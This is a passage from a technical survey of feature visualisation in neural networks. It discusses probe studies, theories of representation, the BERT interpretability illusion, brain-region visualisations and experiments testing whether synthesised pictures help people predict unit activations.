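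Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, trained probes for 148 kinds of object on activations from ResNet50, using 50 photographs with the object and 50 without it. They then deliberately trained a second, faulty probe for each concept to recognise the first probe's false positives. For "horse", these were 50 photographs without a horse that the first probe had classified as containing one. Although their training included no examples of the object, the second probes correctly classified whether it was present 74% of the time across all the concepts, compared with 81% for the ordinary probes. The directions of the two probes for a concept had an average cosine similarity of 0.62, where 1 means identical, while those of the ordinary probes for "sink" and "toilet" had a similarity of only 0.44. Much of an ordinary probe's success therefore seems to come from things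 that accompany the object.

The pictures revealed some of this. The picture for the ordinary "car" probe contains stretches of road and vegetation, and so does the picture for the deliberately wrong one. The researchers subtracted the shared part from the ordinary direction v:

v_new = v − (v · w)w

where w is the wrong probe's direction, with length 1. The road and vegetation became much less prominent. They also trained probes to match the object's outline in each photograph, and these produced cars with less road, boats with less water and horses with less grass.

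An independent test modestly supported what these pictures suggested, that the outline probes depended less on the background than the ordinary probes did. When the researchers put random backgrounds behind the objects in the test photographs, the accuracy of the ordinary probes fell from 83% to 55%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The accuracy of the outline probes fell only from 63% to 59%, but they were still far from reliable.

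The synthesised pictures did not show at least one cue that the probes used. Many "building" probes relied on an upper corner of the photograph, possibly to check for sky, a sign of an outdoor scene. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues found this by mapping where in a photograph the probe's score comes from, and they report that other visualisations do not easily show it. Probes that ignore position were much less likely to rely on the corner, yet for most types of probe, ignoring position hardly changed the synthesised pictures. The search that produces the pictures may be partly responsible, because its random crops and rotations make it hard for a picture to show that position matters.

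This doesn't show that a viewer could tell good probes from bad ones by their pictures. No probe was fully aligned with its concept, so the researchers had no fully aligned example for comparison. They also compared the pictures themselves and reported no test with other viewers. A road in the picture is a good reason to doubt the label "car", but the absence of a road is a much weaker reason to accept it.

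### Properties without a name

Some features may have no right name. According to Räz, part of a network's activity could fail to match any human concept either because it represents nothing or because it represents something people cannot grasp. Adversarial patterns could belong to either group, since some of them may be useful for prediction.

The picture of such a unit would probably still look like something recognisable, because regularisers make the images more legible. An interpreter will tend to name the unit with the closest familiar word.

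A network may also divide up familiar things in an unfamiliar way. Räz compares this with colour words. Languages divide the same palette into different numbers of colours, and changing the number can move all the boundaries. What one unit represents may also depend on how many units the layer has and what the others respond to. ImageNet's 1000 classes include 117 breeds of dog, so a network trained on them might have units that each cover a few breeds from certain angles, and none for dogs' faces in general. Calling one of these units a "dog-face detector" would then be only roughly correct. Räz acknowledges that the comparison is limited, because networks seem to build complex concepts out of simpler ones and colour terms do not form such a hierarchy.

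### An illustrative calculation

Bayes' theorem can show how much the label depends on what the interpreter believed beforehand. The numbers here are invented. An interpreter sees a picture that looks like a dog's face and considers three hypotheses about the unit. The probability of each one, given the picture, is

P(H | picture) = P(picture | H) × P(H) / P(picture)

A unit for dogs' faces would produce a picture that looks like a dog's face with a probability of 0.8. A unit for fur with dark spots would do so with a probability of 0.4, because viewers easily mistake the spots for eyes and a nose. A unit that responds to both dogs' faces and car bodies would also do so with a probability of 0.4, because the search might instead return a car or a mixture of the two.

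| Hypothesis | Probability of the picture | First interpreter, before | First interpreter, after | Second interpreter, before | Second interpreter, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs' faces | 0.8 | 50% | 67% | 20% | 33% |
| Fur with dark spots | 0.4 | 30% | 20% | 40% | 33% |
| Dogs' faces and car bodies | 0.4 | 20% | 13% | 40% | 33% |

For the first interpreter, the products of the two probabilities are 0.40, 0.12 and 0.08, which add up to 0.60, so "dog-face detector" has a two-thirds chance of being right (0.40/0.60). For the second, all three products are 0.16, so the three explanations are equally likely. The second interpreter may have seen many mixed units in the same layer, which would be a good reason for those priors. Both reason correctly from the same picture, but only the first has grounds to favour "dog-face detector".

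Running more searches may add almost no evidence, because a mixed unit that gives a dog's face once may give one every time. Most of Erhan and colleagues' runs agreed with one another. If the second interpreter ran two more searches and both gave dogs' faces, the probability would rise to 50% and then to 67% only if the searches were independent. Photographs of cars would separate the first and third hypotheses much better.

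The calculation also assumes that one of the three hypotheses is true. Suppose the first interpreter gives a prior of 20% to a property without a name that would produce this picture with a probability of 0.8, and reduces the other priors in proportion. The probability of dogs' faces given the picture then drops from 67% to 50%. This is an example of the bad-lot problem, which the interpreter could not discover by further work on the original three hypotheses.

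### What would make the label true

Assigning a probability to the claim that the unit detects dogs' faces makes sense only if there is a fact about what it detects. Philosophers have long tried to explain what makes an animal's internal state represent one thing rather than another, and some now apply the same ideas to neural networks.

They begin by separating a representation's vehicle from its content. The vehicle is the part of the system that does the representing, such as a neuron or a direction, and the content is what it represents, such as fur. *What the hell is a representation, anyway?* observes that researchers use "feature" for both. In one influential paper, features are things inside the network that weights connect, while in another they are mostly things in the image, such as a dog's snout. The argument about neurons and directions concerns vehicles, whereas the argument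 about dogs' faces and fur concerns content. A researcher can get one right and the other wrong. (Theories of what the picture itself depicts concern a different vehicle, the image on the page.)

According to informational theories, a state represents what it carries information about. Suppose dogs' faces appear in 2% of photographs, and a unit is active for 90% of those photographs and for 1% of the rest. When the unit is active, the probability of a dog's face rises from 2% to 65%. The unit seems to detect dogs' faces, but its activation also makes dog collars, leads and lawns more probable, and a simple informational theory gives no reason to exclude them from what it represents. Such a theory also makes mistakes hard to explain. If channel 143 reliably responds to certain spoons, it carries information about "dog fur or such a spoon", so under the theory its response to a spoon is correct.

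It should be possible for a representation to be wrong. Teleological theories allow for this by tying a state's content to its function, or what it is for. Evolution or learning supplies the function in an animal, and training is the obvious source in a network. A channel would then represent fur if its weights took their present form because responding to fur reduced the training error. A response to a spoon would be a misrepresentation, even if spoons activated the channel every time.

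A unit's function does not always determine a single content, though. If every dog in the training photographs had fur with the same texture, responding to the texture would have reduced the error as much as responding to dog fur, so training would not distinguish the two. Mixed units are easier to handle on this theory. A unit's responses to cats and to cars could both have reduced the error, which would give it two functions.

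On a teleological theory, a unit's response to a synthesised picture may be a misrepresentation. The picture contains no dog, yet it activates the supposed dog-face detector more strongly than any dog does. It could therefore exaggerate the features that are most effective at activating the unit in error, and an interpreter who names the unit's content directly from the picture risks naming those features instead of what the unit represents.

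According to a third family of theories, a set of internal states represents a set of things if the relations among the states match the relations among the things. A single unit would then have content only as part of a larger pattern, so its picture alone could never be enough to name it.

Williams and colleagues describe Harding's attempt to turn criteria from these theories into practical recommendations about which probes and interventions to use. They also discuss Levinstein and Herrmann's argument that a state in a language model that merely carries information does not count as a belief unless the model uses it. If the same holds for representation in general, a content claim can be true only if something like the use claim is also true, and a picture alone cannot show that.

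### Whether networks consist of discrete features

Naming units one at a time also assumes that there are separate things to name. The strong version of this assumption is that everything a network represents consists of directions in activation space, each with a meaning that people could understand by itself, while the weak version is that only some of what it represents takes this form.

The weak form has considerable support. Many channels of InceptionV1 give recognisable pictures, curve detectors appear in many different vision networks, and the stable directions of sparse autoencoders carry most of the relevant signal. These successes also make the strong form a reasonable working assumption, because researchers can use it to decide what to look for next. If the strong form were true, a large enough catalogue of named features would completely describe the network.

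However, the success of the weak form is not much evidence for the strong one, because researchers report the features they managed to find. Some intermediate results in a computation mean nothing outside it. A program that repeats a step ten times needs a counter, but the counter does not correspond to anything in the program's input. A system can also act on information it never stores in one place. A chess program that prefers one move after searching thousands of positions may contain no single state that represents the reason.

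The idea of a simple feature is also less clear than it looks. "Dog" can be one concept or a combination of 117 breeds. A network that represents three colours and three shapes needs only six features, but a large enough autoencoder could assign a direction to each of the nine colour-shape combinations. Each direction would have a clear name and picture, but a list of all nine would still be a wrong description of how the network works.

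Someone judging a single picture does not need to settle this dispute, because it is enough if this particular unit has a simple meaning, and there may be good evidence that it does. The mistake is to assume the strong view without saying so, and to reason that since the unit must mean something simple and the picture looks like a dog's face, the unit detects dogs' faces. In the calculation above, that assumption would reduce the 20% set aside for a nameless property to zero and raise the probability of the dog-face label from 50% back to 67% without any new evidence.

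## Testing the picture against other inputs

A researcher can test the name "dog-face detector" without deciding what makes such a label true. If photographs of dogs' faces activate the unit no more than other photographs do, the response claim is false and little remains to support the name. A visualisation alone guarantees almost nothing about how a unit responds to photographs, so researchers have to run other images through the network. The quickest test takes a fraction of a second, and the most demanding needs volunteers in a brain scanner. It makes sense to start with the quick tests, because they can refute a claim before anyone runs the others.

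### Feeding the saved image back in

The search works with exact numbers, but most image files store each colour value as one of 256 levels, so saving the picture for publication changes each number by up to 0.002. For the invented unit with 150,528 weights of 0.01 or −0.01, these rounding errors could in principle change the activation by almost 3, but they mostly cancel out, and a typical change is about 0.004. Compression is more of a risk, because formats such as JPEG save space by discarding fine detail. That could remove much of the nearly invisible speckle that raised this unit's activation by about 15.

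The researcher should therefore run the published file itself through the network and compare the unit's activation with its activations for photographs. Görgün and colleagues made a similar comparison for 90 middle-layer units of ResNet50, using three pictures per unit and the 50 ImageNet photographs that activated each unit most. On average, activation for the pictures differed from activation for the photographs by +0.16 for VITAL, −0.81 for Olah and colleagues' method and −0.97 for MACO. If photographs activate a unit more than its picture does, the picture is not the input that activates the unit most, though it may still be the strongest input the method allows if the method's constraints rule those photographs out.

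A very high activation can also be a sign that a synthesised image doesn't show what the unit responds to in photographs. Geirhos and colleagues added filters to one layer of a ResNet-50, with a threshold above the highest value that any photograph had produced. Suppose the threshold was 10. The added filter outputs zero for every photograph, but adds 20 for a synthesised image that reaches 30. The search then follows the added filter instead of the original unit. All 512 units in the layer ended up with nearly identical pictures, but the network's accuracy did not change.

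The alteration works because synthesised images usually activate units far more than photographs do. Units never reached such activations during training, so their behaviour there may have little to do with their behaviour on photographs. In a network trained to resist adversarial examples, synthesised images and photographs produced more similar activations, and some photographs activated a unit slightly more than its visualisation did. The researchers had to lower the threshold for that network, and its accuracy fell from 63.92% to 63.78%.

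### Photographs from the whole range of activations

Papers that include dataset examples usually show only the few photographs that activate the unit most. If these all contain fur, they can show that strongly activating photographs tend to have fur in them, but not that the unit responds to fur in general. Suppose a collection has 10,000 photographs with fur, and the unit is active for only 500 of them, all close-ups. Every top example shows fur, yet the unit is inactive for the other 95%. To discover this, a researcher has to gather photographs with fur first and then record the unit's activation for each.

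The top examples may also differ from other photographs that activate the unit. A researcher can check this by sorting a collection by activation, dividing it into five equal bands, drawing 20 photographs at random from each, and asking someone who doesn't know which band each photograph came from to count how many show fur. If the share rises steadily from 5% in the lowest band to 60% in the highest, the activation tracks fur over its whole range. If all of the top ten photographs show fur but the share is about 10% in every band, fur explains only the extreme cases.

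*A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* describes a further problem with selecting every photograph above a cut-off. High activations are rarer than moderate ones, so many of the selected photographs lie just above the cut-off. If the number of photographs halves with each extra unit of activation, half of those selected are within one unit of the cut-off. The paper warns that a slightly different cut-off can therefore change many of the examples and make the feature seem to mean something different. The effect was modest in the paper's simulation, which used an invented two-dimensional distribution instead of images. Raising the target average activation from 7 to 7.08 moved 3.5% of the probability with a cut-off and 1.9% with the paper's smoother weighting. Sampling from every band avoids the problem because the selection doesn't depend on a single cut-off.

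Checking the photographs that activate a unit most strongly would expose the circuit that gave a feather unit a picture of a donut, because those photographs would show feathers. But a determined adversary could manipulate these dataset examples too, as researchers did in later work that Geirhos and colleagues cite.

### More than one dataset

The photographs also depend on the collection they come from. The best-known demonstration, *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021), used sentences instead of photographs. BERT, a language model released by Google in 2018, converts a sentence into a list of 768 numbers. The researchers treated each number as the activation of one neuron in the last layer. They ran the model on 624,712 sentences from Quora questions, two sets of Wikipedia text, and novels.

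The Quora questions that most activated neuron 221 were about the meanings of songs. In one of the Wikipedia sets, the top sentences began with a date and described an event. In the novels, the top sentences described someone taking an object out of a briefcase, a pocket or a coat. A researcher with only one of these collections would have had a clear name for the neuron and no reason to doubt it.

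To find out how common this was, the researchers had two annotators look for a pattern in each of several sets of ten sentences. Some sets contained the top sentences for a neuron, some the top sentences for a random direction in activation space, and some random sentences. The annotators knew which collection the sentences came from, but not whether they were top sentences or random ones.

| Ten sentences shown | Both annotators found a pattern | Neither did | They disagreed |
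|---|---|---|---|
| Top sentences for a neuron (25 sets) | 80% | 12% | 8% |
| Top sentences for a random direction (33 sets) | 82% | 0% | 18% |
| Random sentences (29 sets) | 14% | 48% | 38% |

The patterns were real in the sense that random sentences seldom had them. But each neuron had an average of 2.5 different patterns across the four collections, and random directions produced patterns as often as neurons did. So a clear theme among a neuron's top examples is weak evidence that the neuron is a meaningful unit.

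Bolukbasi and colleagues explain the effect mainly by the way BERT arranges sentences. Each collection occupies its own region of activation space, and sentences that are close together tend to have similar subjects. The most extreme sentences in almost any direction will therefore share a theme, and that theme will differ between collections. Unusual sentences make this worse. One question about a Snoop Dogg lyric was a top sentence for 56 neurons, and the most unusual 1% of Quora sentences filled 48% of the places in the lists of top sentences, though the illusion persisted without them. The annotators also contributed, since one recorded an average of 0.56 patterns per set and another 1.6.

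The researchers got a more encouraging result when they examined the whole range of activations. For each neuron and each of 915 common words or word parts, they divided the sentences into five bands by activation and checked whether the word became steadily more or less frequent across the bands. Chance alone would produce a steady trend in 1.7% of cases within a single collection, and in all four independent collections in less than one case in ten million. The researchers found a trend in 23% to 30% of cases within a single collection, and in 1.9% of cases in all four. Some neurons therefore do track particular words in every collection, though far fewer than appear to in any one collection.

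Bolukbasi and colleagues suggested looking for the same effect in image networks, which is worth doing because ImageNet, with its many dog breeds, is also a narrow selection. Their experiment does not show how often photographs mislead in this way. A researcher who has named a unit from ImageNet photographs could repeat the test on another collection, preferably one with different subjects.

Mixing sources helps only if the researcher reports where the top examples came from. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) reported this for neurons in language models, using the Pile, a text collection made up of many smaller ones. Each set of examples came from at least two of the smaller collections. Two is not many, and the paper acknowledges that a neuron could still activate most strongly only in particular contexts.

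The most direct way to test a claim about what a unit responds to is to show the network photographs. If several hundred photographs of fur leave the unit inactive, the claim that it responds to fur is false, however furry the visualisation looks. This test can't separate two properties that occur together in every available collection. To separate them, a researcher has to make images that contain one property without the other, as researchers did for curve detectors by drawing curves.

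### Comparing the paths through the network

A picture and a photograph may activate the same unit for different reasons. In the altered InceptionV1, donut pictures and feather photographs activate the same unit through different parts of the added circuit. Geirhos and colleagues asked whether something similar happens in ordinary networks. Cat photographs have paws and whiskers in common, so they should activate some of the same units in the layers before the "cat" output. A picture that explains how the network recognises cats should activate many of those units too.

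They measured this with Spearman's rank correlation, which compares the order of two lists of activations and ignores how large the activations are. Suppose a layer has four units, and two cat photographs give activations of (9, 5, 2, 0) and (7, 6, 1, 0). The order is the same, so the correlation is 1. If the picture for the cat class gives (0, 3, 8, 6), the order is nearly reversed, and the picture's correlation with either photograph is −0.8.

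Raw correlations vary from layer to layer, so the researchers put them on a common scale:

score = (ρ_picture − ρ_different) / (ρ_same − ρ_different)

Here ρ_picture is the average correlation between pictures of a class and photographs of that class, ρ_same is the average between photographs of the same class, and ρ_different is the average between photographs of different classes. For cats, a score of 1 means the picture resembles cat photographs as much as they resemble one another, and a score of 0 means it resembles them no more than a photograph from another class, such as pizza, does.

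They chose ten classes at random and made ten pictures of each with Olah and colleagues' 2017 method. They compared these with correctly classified photographs across InceptionV1's 138 layers and sub-layers. Comparing every pair of photographs from different classes would have taken about 1800 years, so they used a sample. The similarity score stayed near 0 through the first two thirds of the network and rose only in the last third. Two other similarity measures gave the same result.

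Geirhos and colleagues would accept low scores in the early layers, since a visualisation need not share a photograph's fine detail. They object to the low scores in later layers that Olah and colleagues describe as responding to object parts. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that these visualisations do not explain how the network processes photographs.

The later rise in similarity does little to show that the pictures are reliable. The search maximises a class score computed by the last layers, so activations in those layers are bound to become somewhat like those for images of the class. Similar activations can also arise through different paths in the network. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) makes a related distinction in its study of methods that estimate which parts of an image matter. It compares activations layer by layer to see whether the network's internal state is preserved,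 but uses a separate intervention to establish functional dependence.

A score near 0 may overstate the difference, though. The comparison covers every position in a layer (802,816 values in the largest), so the right texture in the wrong place lowers the score. Photographs of one class also differ in where things appear, but most have one main object, whereas a visualisation may repeat a pattern across the image. A researcher could test how much this matters by averaging each channel over its grid before comparing. The scale can also exaggerate small differences. Geirhos and colleagues left out layers where the two reference values differed by less than 0.01, but if they differ by 0.02, a change of 0.01 in the correlation still moves the score by 0.5.

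The comparison may also penalise a good picture of the cat class for leaving out the sofa and the carpet, because units that respond to furniture would then activate differently than they do for a typical cat photograph. Giving more weight to units that contribute to the cat score would make the test fairer.

### Whether strangeness explains the difference

An anonymous reviewer asked whether the visualisations fail this test only because they are unlike the photographs the network was trained on. Geirhos and colleagues therefore tried two other collections. ImageNet-V2 has new photographs of the same classes as ImageNet, and standard networks are roughly 10 to 15 percentage points less accurate on them. NINCO has only objects from outside ImageNet's classes. If unfamiliarity were enough to disrupt the processing, two photographs of the same kind of object from either collection should also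 produce dissimilar activations. Their activations were still much more alike than those of a visualisation and an ImageNet photograph, except in the last few layers.

This rules out the idea that any unfamiliar image would fail, but not the reviewer's explanation, because NINCO consists of photographs and a synthesised image can be much stranger than a photograph of an unfamiliar object. Geirhos and colleagues accept this possibility. But even if the explanation is right, it would not support a response claim, because a picture so strange that the network processes it differently from photographs is a poor guide to how the network responds to photographs.

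The result also covers only one method applied to the last layer of one network, and Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge that other networks might give different results. They chose the last layer because its labels show which photographs belong with which unit. For a middle-layer unit, a researcher could use the unit's top photographs as the matching group, but would then face all the problems of choosing them.

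Passing the test would not establish what a unit responds to. For example, a unit might respond to grass in a network whose training photographs all show cows on grass. If its visualisation shows a realistic cow on grass, the network will process the picture much like a photograph, and the test will not reveal that the cow is irrelevant to the unit.

They recommend that anyone who proposes a new visualisation method run this test on it. Few newer methods, if any, seem to have published scores. Görgün and colleagues ran a narrower comparison, using five breeds of dog and only the layer before the output. On a two-dimensional map of the activations, VITAL's pictures fell among the photographs of the right breed, while those made with Olah and colleagues' method collapsed to a single point far from all of them. VITAL optimises for this kind of match, which partly explains the result and would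 also partly explain a good score on the full test.

### Class outputs and planted features

Researchers can also test the method on units whose behaviour is already known. Class outputs are the easiest, because the training labels fix what they should respond to. In one part of their 58-person study, Görgün and colleagues showed people visualisations of classes without the labels and asked for a word or short description. A language program then scored how close each answer was to the class name. The median score for VITAL was more than 0.2 above that of the other methods. The weakest 5% of VITAL's visualisations reached about 0.5, against 0.25 for the others.

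This is a fair test of legibility, since the participants had no label. It is weaker evidence about the unit, because VITAL's standard class pictures don't depend on the output unit's weights. Feeding a picture back into the network can expose a different kind of error. MACO's picture of a Maltese dog scored highest for silky terrier (probability 0.41) and second highest for coral reef (0.20). A photograph of a Maltese dog scored 0.98 for the correct class.

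A planted feature is a cue that the researcher trains the network to use. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) describes a network trained to distinguish cats from automobiles. Every automobile photograph used for training has a white square of 5 by 5 pixels in the top-left corner, and no cat photograph does. The book measures how often the peak of a saliency map lands on the square, and does the same for Grad-CAM, a method that maps the regions contributing to a class score. On photographs with the square, the saliency map's peak landed on it 96% of the time and Grad-CAM's 100%. On photographs without it, the peaks still landed in that corner 56% and 92% of the time, respectively. For a network trained without the square, they rarely landed there.

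The same design would suit feature visualisation. A researcher could make pictures of the automobile output for both networks and ask someone who doesn't know which is which to look for a white square. If the square is missing from the pictures made from the network that uses it, the method has missed a cue known to matter. Random shifts and rotations during the search could cause this failure, as they may have with Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues' "building" probes. If the square appears, the method can reveal a simple, visible cue, but it might still miss a subtle one.

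Geirhos and colleagues' altered networks are also planted tests, and the standard method fails them. They are a harder test than the white square because the researchers designed them to make the search produce misleading images.

### Models of the brain

Decades of experiments have established what some brain regions respond to, so neuroscience provides a different kind of known answer. TRIBE v2 predicts activity at about 20,000 points on the surface of the brain from the activations of a network trained on video. Its training did not specify that one region prefers faces or another motion. Bladon and Bent synthesised greyscale images for seven regions, using five random starts for each and the same settings throughout. They maximised the target region's predicted activation minus the average elsewhere, with a small penalty on the strength of the image's wave patterns.

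| Region | Known preference | What the images contained | Predicted activation, best of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| V1 | Small oriented edges | Dense small edges and swirls | 0.155 |
| V2 | Contours and textures | Much like V1, with more junctions | 0.138 |
| V3 | Contours and textures | Larger patterns | 0.179 |
| V4 | Curves, shape fragments, colour | Curves two to three times the scale of V1's patterns | 0.292 |
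| MT | Motion | Radial or diagonal streaks | 0.490 |
| Fusiform face area | Faces | Eyes, noses, jaw outlines | 0.339 |
| Parahippocampal place area | Scenes and buildings | Parallel straight lines | 0.266 |

The match is good for faces and suggestive for motion, especially given that the search could produce only still images. Bladon and Bent sensibly decline to interpret the straight lines as scenes. But they judged the images knowing which region each one was for, and it is easier to connect streaks with motion when you are looking for it. A stricter test would show people the 35 images without labels and ask them to match each one to a region, where guessing would get about five right.

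The predicted activations also show that some images were not specific to their targets. The V3 image activated V4 more than V3 (0.251 against 0.179), which Bladon and Bent report as the only exception. Their figures contain another exception. The V2 image activated V1 more than V2 (0.158 against 0.138), and activated V1 slightly more than V1's own image did. This was possible because the search maximised the difference between the target and the rest of the brain, not the target's activation alone.

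Within the face area, the image with the highest activation was not the clearest face. Bladon and Bent therefore recommend choosing representative images by inspection. That is reasonable for an illustration, but it weakens a test. The substituted face in their main figure weakened theirs in this way. For a region with no known preference, nobody would know which image to pick. Showing the images from every run avoids having to choose.

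If no faces had appeared, it would have been unclear whether TRIBE v2 had failed to learn the region's preference or the search had failed to reveal it. The faces that did appear make both failures less likely, but they are evidence only about the model, since Bladon and Bent did not measure any brains.

Shinkle and Lescroart (2025), in *Visualizing and Controlling Cortical Responses Using Voxel-Weighted Activation Maximization*, did take that step. Their model was a weighted sum of about 78,000 activations from 21 layers of Inception V3, a later relative of InceptionV1. They fitted the weights to brain scans of people watching two hours of film clips, then synthesised images for single voxels (the small blocks of tissue that a scanner measures) and for whole regions.

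Some of the single-voxel images tested a specific prediction. One part of V2 in the left half of the brain responds to the lower right of what a person sees, and one part in the right half responds to the upper left. The images for voxels in these two parts had high-contrast patches in those places. The images for voxels in face areas showed eyes and mouths.

The researchers also tested images made for whole brain regions by showing them to people in a scanner. The five regions were V3, an object area, the face area, a body area and a scene area. In both people whose results are described individually, four of the five regions responded more to the images made for them than to images made for the other regions. The difference was statistically significant for the body, face and scene areas in the first person, but only for the face area in the second. Each comparison used 20 measurements,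 so the non-significant results may reflect limited data as much as poor images.

They also made images from the average predictions for four people and showed them to a separate group of four. V3, the body area and the face area each responded significantly more to the images made for it. The scene area also responded more to its images, but the difference was not significant. The images therefore captured something common to different people's brains.

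This experiment tests an activation claim in the brain. Shinkle and Lescroart did not compare the synthesised images with photographs, so they did not show that the synthesised images activate a region more strongly than natural images can. They also did not vary an image's contents to find out which part mattered. A face area that responds to an image with eyes, a mouth and a particular arrangement of dark patches could be responding to any of the three.

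## Testing whether the picture helps people predict the unit

Researchers print feature visualisations for people to look at. If a picture conveys what a unit responds to, someone who has seen it should predict the unit's activation for a new photograph better than someone who hasn't. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, defines an explanation's utility as this difference:

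utility = P(correct prediction | with explanation) − P(correct prediction | no explanation)

If people predict correctly 82% of the time with a picture and 50% of the time without one, the picture's utility is 32 percentage points. We subtract the accuracy without a picture because people can often guess what a network will respond to from what they know about photographs.

### Choosing between two photographs

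*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) tested this on channels in the middle of InceptionV1. Participants saw two photographs, one that activated a channel very strongly and one that activated it very weakly, and had to say which activated it strongly. Except in a control condition, participants also saw nine reference images that activated the channel strongly and nine that activated it weakly. These were either feature visualisations made with Olah and colleagues' 2017 method or other photographs.

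Ten people who knew about convolutional networks judged 45 channels, 36 chosen at random and nine chosen for their clear synthesised images. They were right 82% of the time with synthesised images as references, 92% with photographs and about 50% with no reference images. The synthesised images helped a lot, but photographs, which the researchers included only as a baseline, helped more. Participants were also more confident with photographs and gave correct answers almost four seconds faster.

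A second experiment used 80 channels and 23 people, 13 of whom had no expertise. The experts did no better than the others, though a study this small could miss a modest difference. The number of reference images mattered more. Given a single strongly activating image, which is all that many papers print, people scored 64% if it was synthesised and 73% if it was a photograph. They scored 72% with nine synthesised images and 91% with nine photographs. Channels chosen for their clear pictures were slightly easier to predict than random ones, but the difference was not significant.

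Photographs arguably have an unfair advantage as references, because participants are also asked about photographs. Borowski and colleagues reply that people mostly want to know how a unit behaves on natural images, which is a good answer if the picture is meant to support a claim about how the unit responds.

A high score doesn't show that anyone has named the unit correctly. If a channel's top photographs all show a dog with a tennis ball, the correct answer will usually be another photograph of a dog with a ball, so a participant can choose it without knowing whether the channel responds to the dog or the ball.

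### Predicting the effect of covering part of a photograph

Olah and colleagues (2017) argued for synthesis mainly because it separates what causes a unit to activate from what merely accompanies the cause. In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (2021), Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues reasoned that people who know the cause should be able to predict the effect of removing it. They took photographs that strongly activated a channel, made two copies of each, and covered part of each copy with a grey or coloured square. They placed the square where it lowered the activation most in one copy and least in the other. Participants had to choose the copy that activated the channel more.

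The researchers tested 18 channels of InceptionV1 on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each of five groups had 50 people. One group saw nine synthesised images of the channel, one saw nine photographs, one saw a mixture, and one saw photographs blurred everywhere except in the most important patch. The last group saw no reference images. The researchers also repeated the earlier two-photograph task online, with 260 people and nine of the original channels.

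| Experiment | Synthesised references | Photographs | No references |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two photographs, 10 experts | 82% | 92% | about 50% |
| Two photographs, 23 experts and lay people | 72% | 91% | not tested |
| Two photographs, 260 people online | 65% | 84% | not tested |
| Covered photographs, 250 people online | 67% | 66–67% | 60% |

(The abstract of the 2021 paper gives 68% for synthesised references in the last experiment, and the results section 67%.)

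In the two-photograph task, the score with synthesised images fell from 82% to 65% as the participants and channels changed, so no single figure measures how informative these images are. Participants scored higher with photographs in all three experiments, by 10 percentage points in the first and 19 in each of the other two.

In the covered-photograph task, guessing would give 50%, but people with no references scored 60%. They could do this because networks trained on ImageNet tend to respond to the main object, and a square over blue sky rarely matters. The right comparison for 67% is therefore 60%. To compare the two tasks, suppose a picture tells people the answer in a share k of trials, and that in the rest they do as well as people without a picture. If a is their score and g the score without a picture, then

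k = (a − g) / (1 − g)

This gives 0.64 for the ten experts choosing between two photographs, but only about 0.18 for people judging covered ones.

Even that small benefit may not require any knowledge of the unit. Three of the researchers marked the main object in each photograph, and the rule "choose the copy that hides less of it" was right 63% of the time on average. By majority vote it reached 70%, higher than the score of any group with references. (A vote of three people removes some individual mistakes, so the comparison flatters the rule a little.)

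Carelessness probably doesn't explain the low scores. The two lead researchers took the test and scored only 1 to 6 points higher than the online participants. People also did better when the two squares had very different effects on the activation, as one would expect if they were trying.

This is evidence against the practical form of the 2017 claim, that people learn more about what causes activation from synthesised images than from photographs. It is weaker evidence against the claim that the search produces only what raises the activation, because each square covered 90 by 90 pixels, about 16% of the image. If a channel responds to dogs' eyes, a square over the head hides the eyes along with the snout and fur, so someone who wrongly believes the channel responds to whole faces will still choose correctly. The researchers acknowledge that the squares' fixed size and shape limit how precisely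 they can isolate a cause.

They also did not select channels whose top photographs were misleading, so for many of the 18 there may have been no confusion for a synthesised image to clear up. A sharper test would use the channel with dogs and balls, and photographs in which the two are far enough apart to cover one without the other. People who had seen only photographs of dogs with balls should do little better than chance, while people who had seen an accurate synthesised image should do much better.

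### Other networks and less extreme photographs

Both studies used InceptionV1, the network on which Olah and colleagues developed their method. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) repeated the two-photograph task on nine networks. The largest had 89 million parameters (the numbers set by training), compared with InceptionV1's 6.8 million, and two had first been trained on 400 million images. The study covered 767 units and collected over 130,000 responses, of which 76,000 passed the quality checks.

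People scored around 80% for every network when the references were photographs. None was easier to interpret than InceptionV1, and the two most recent designs, ConvNeXt and the vision transformer, did slightly worse. Synthesised images helped less than photographs for every network tested with both, though they helped more for a ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial examples than for an ordinary one.

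The researchers did not test synthesised images of vision transformers. The standard method gave incoherent pictures, and one step in the available alternative added so much noise that the search was effectively random. MACO has since produced legible pictures of transformers, but Fel and colleagues tested people only on class outputs.

The most worrying result for interpreters came when the researchers used less extreme photographs in each pair. Earlier pairs had used photographs that were among the most and least activating in the whole collection. For two versions of ResNet-50, the researchers drew new pairs from positions starting with the 99th percentile. A photograph at that point is still in the top hundredth, but in a collection of 1.2 million, about 12,000 others activate the unit more. Scores with synthesised images fell almost to 50%, and scores with photographs also fell sharply.

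This could bias the test against the pictures if a unit responded to one kind of thing at its highest activations and another at lower ones. The researchers found that the distribution of activations had a single peak and tapered off smoothly, which they took as a sign that the unit behaves in much the same way across its range. That inference is weak for polysemantic units. A unit whose activation reaches 10 for dogs' faces and 6 for cars could still have a smooth distribution, because the activations for the two kinds of photograph overlap.

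People's confident answers were more often correct than their less confident ones for almost every network when they saw photographs, but for two networks at most when they saw synthesised images. An interpreter's feeling that a synthesised image makes sense is therefore a poor guide to whether it supports a correct prediction.

In *Feature Visualizations do not sufficiently explain hidden units of Artificial Neural Networks*, Wichmann, Brendel and Klein (2023) looked for an upper limit on how much these pictures can explain. Participants matched five sets of example images instead of choosing between two photographs. If each set has exactly one partner, random matching gets one in five right on average, which leaves a wider gap between guessing and a perfect score than a two-way choice does. They concluded that the pictures do not sufficiently explain the units.

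All these experiments come from one group of collaborators, some of whom also wrote the theorems on what a picture can guarantee. Fel and colleagues, who worked separately, also found no significant benefit from the 2017 method, though newer methods may do better. Results also vary widely between units, so a published average is a poor guide to any one picture. A single unit's score is imprecise too, because only about 30 people judged each unit in the nine-network study. If they all guessed, the unit would still score 60% or more about 18% of the time.

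### Replacing the people with a program

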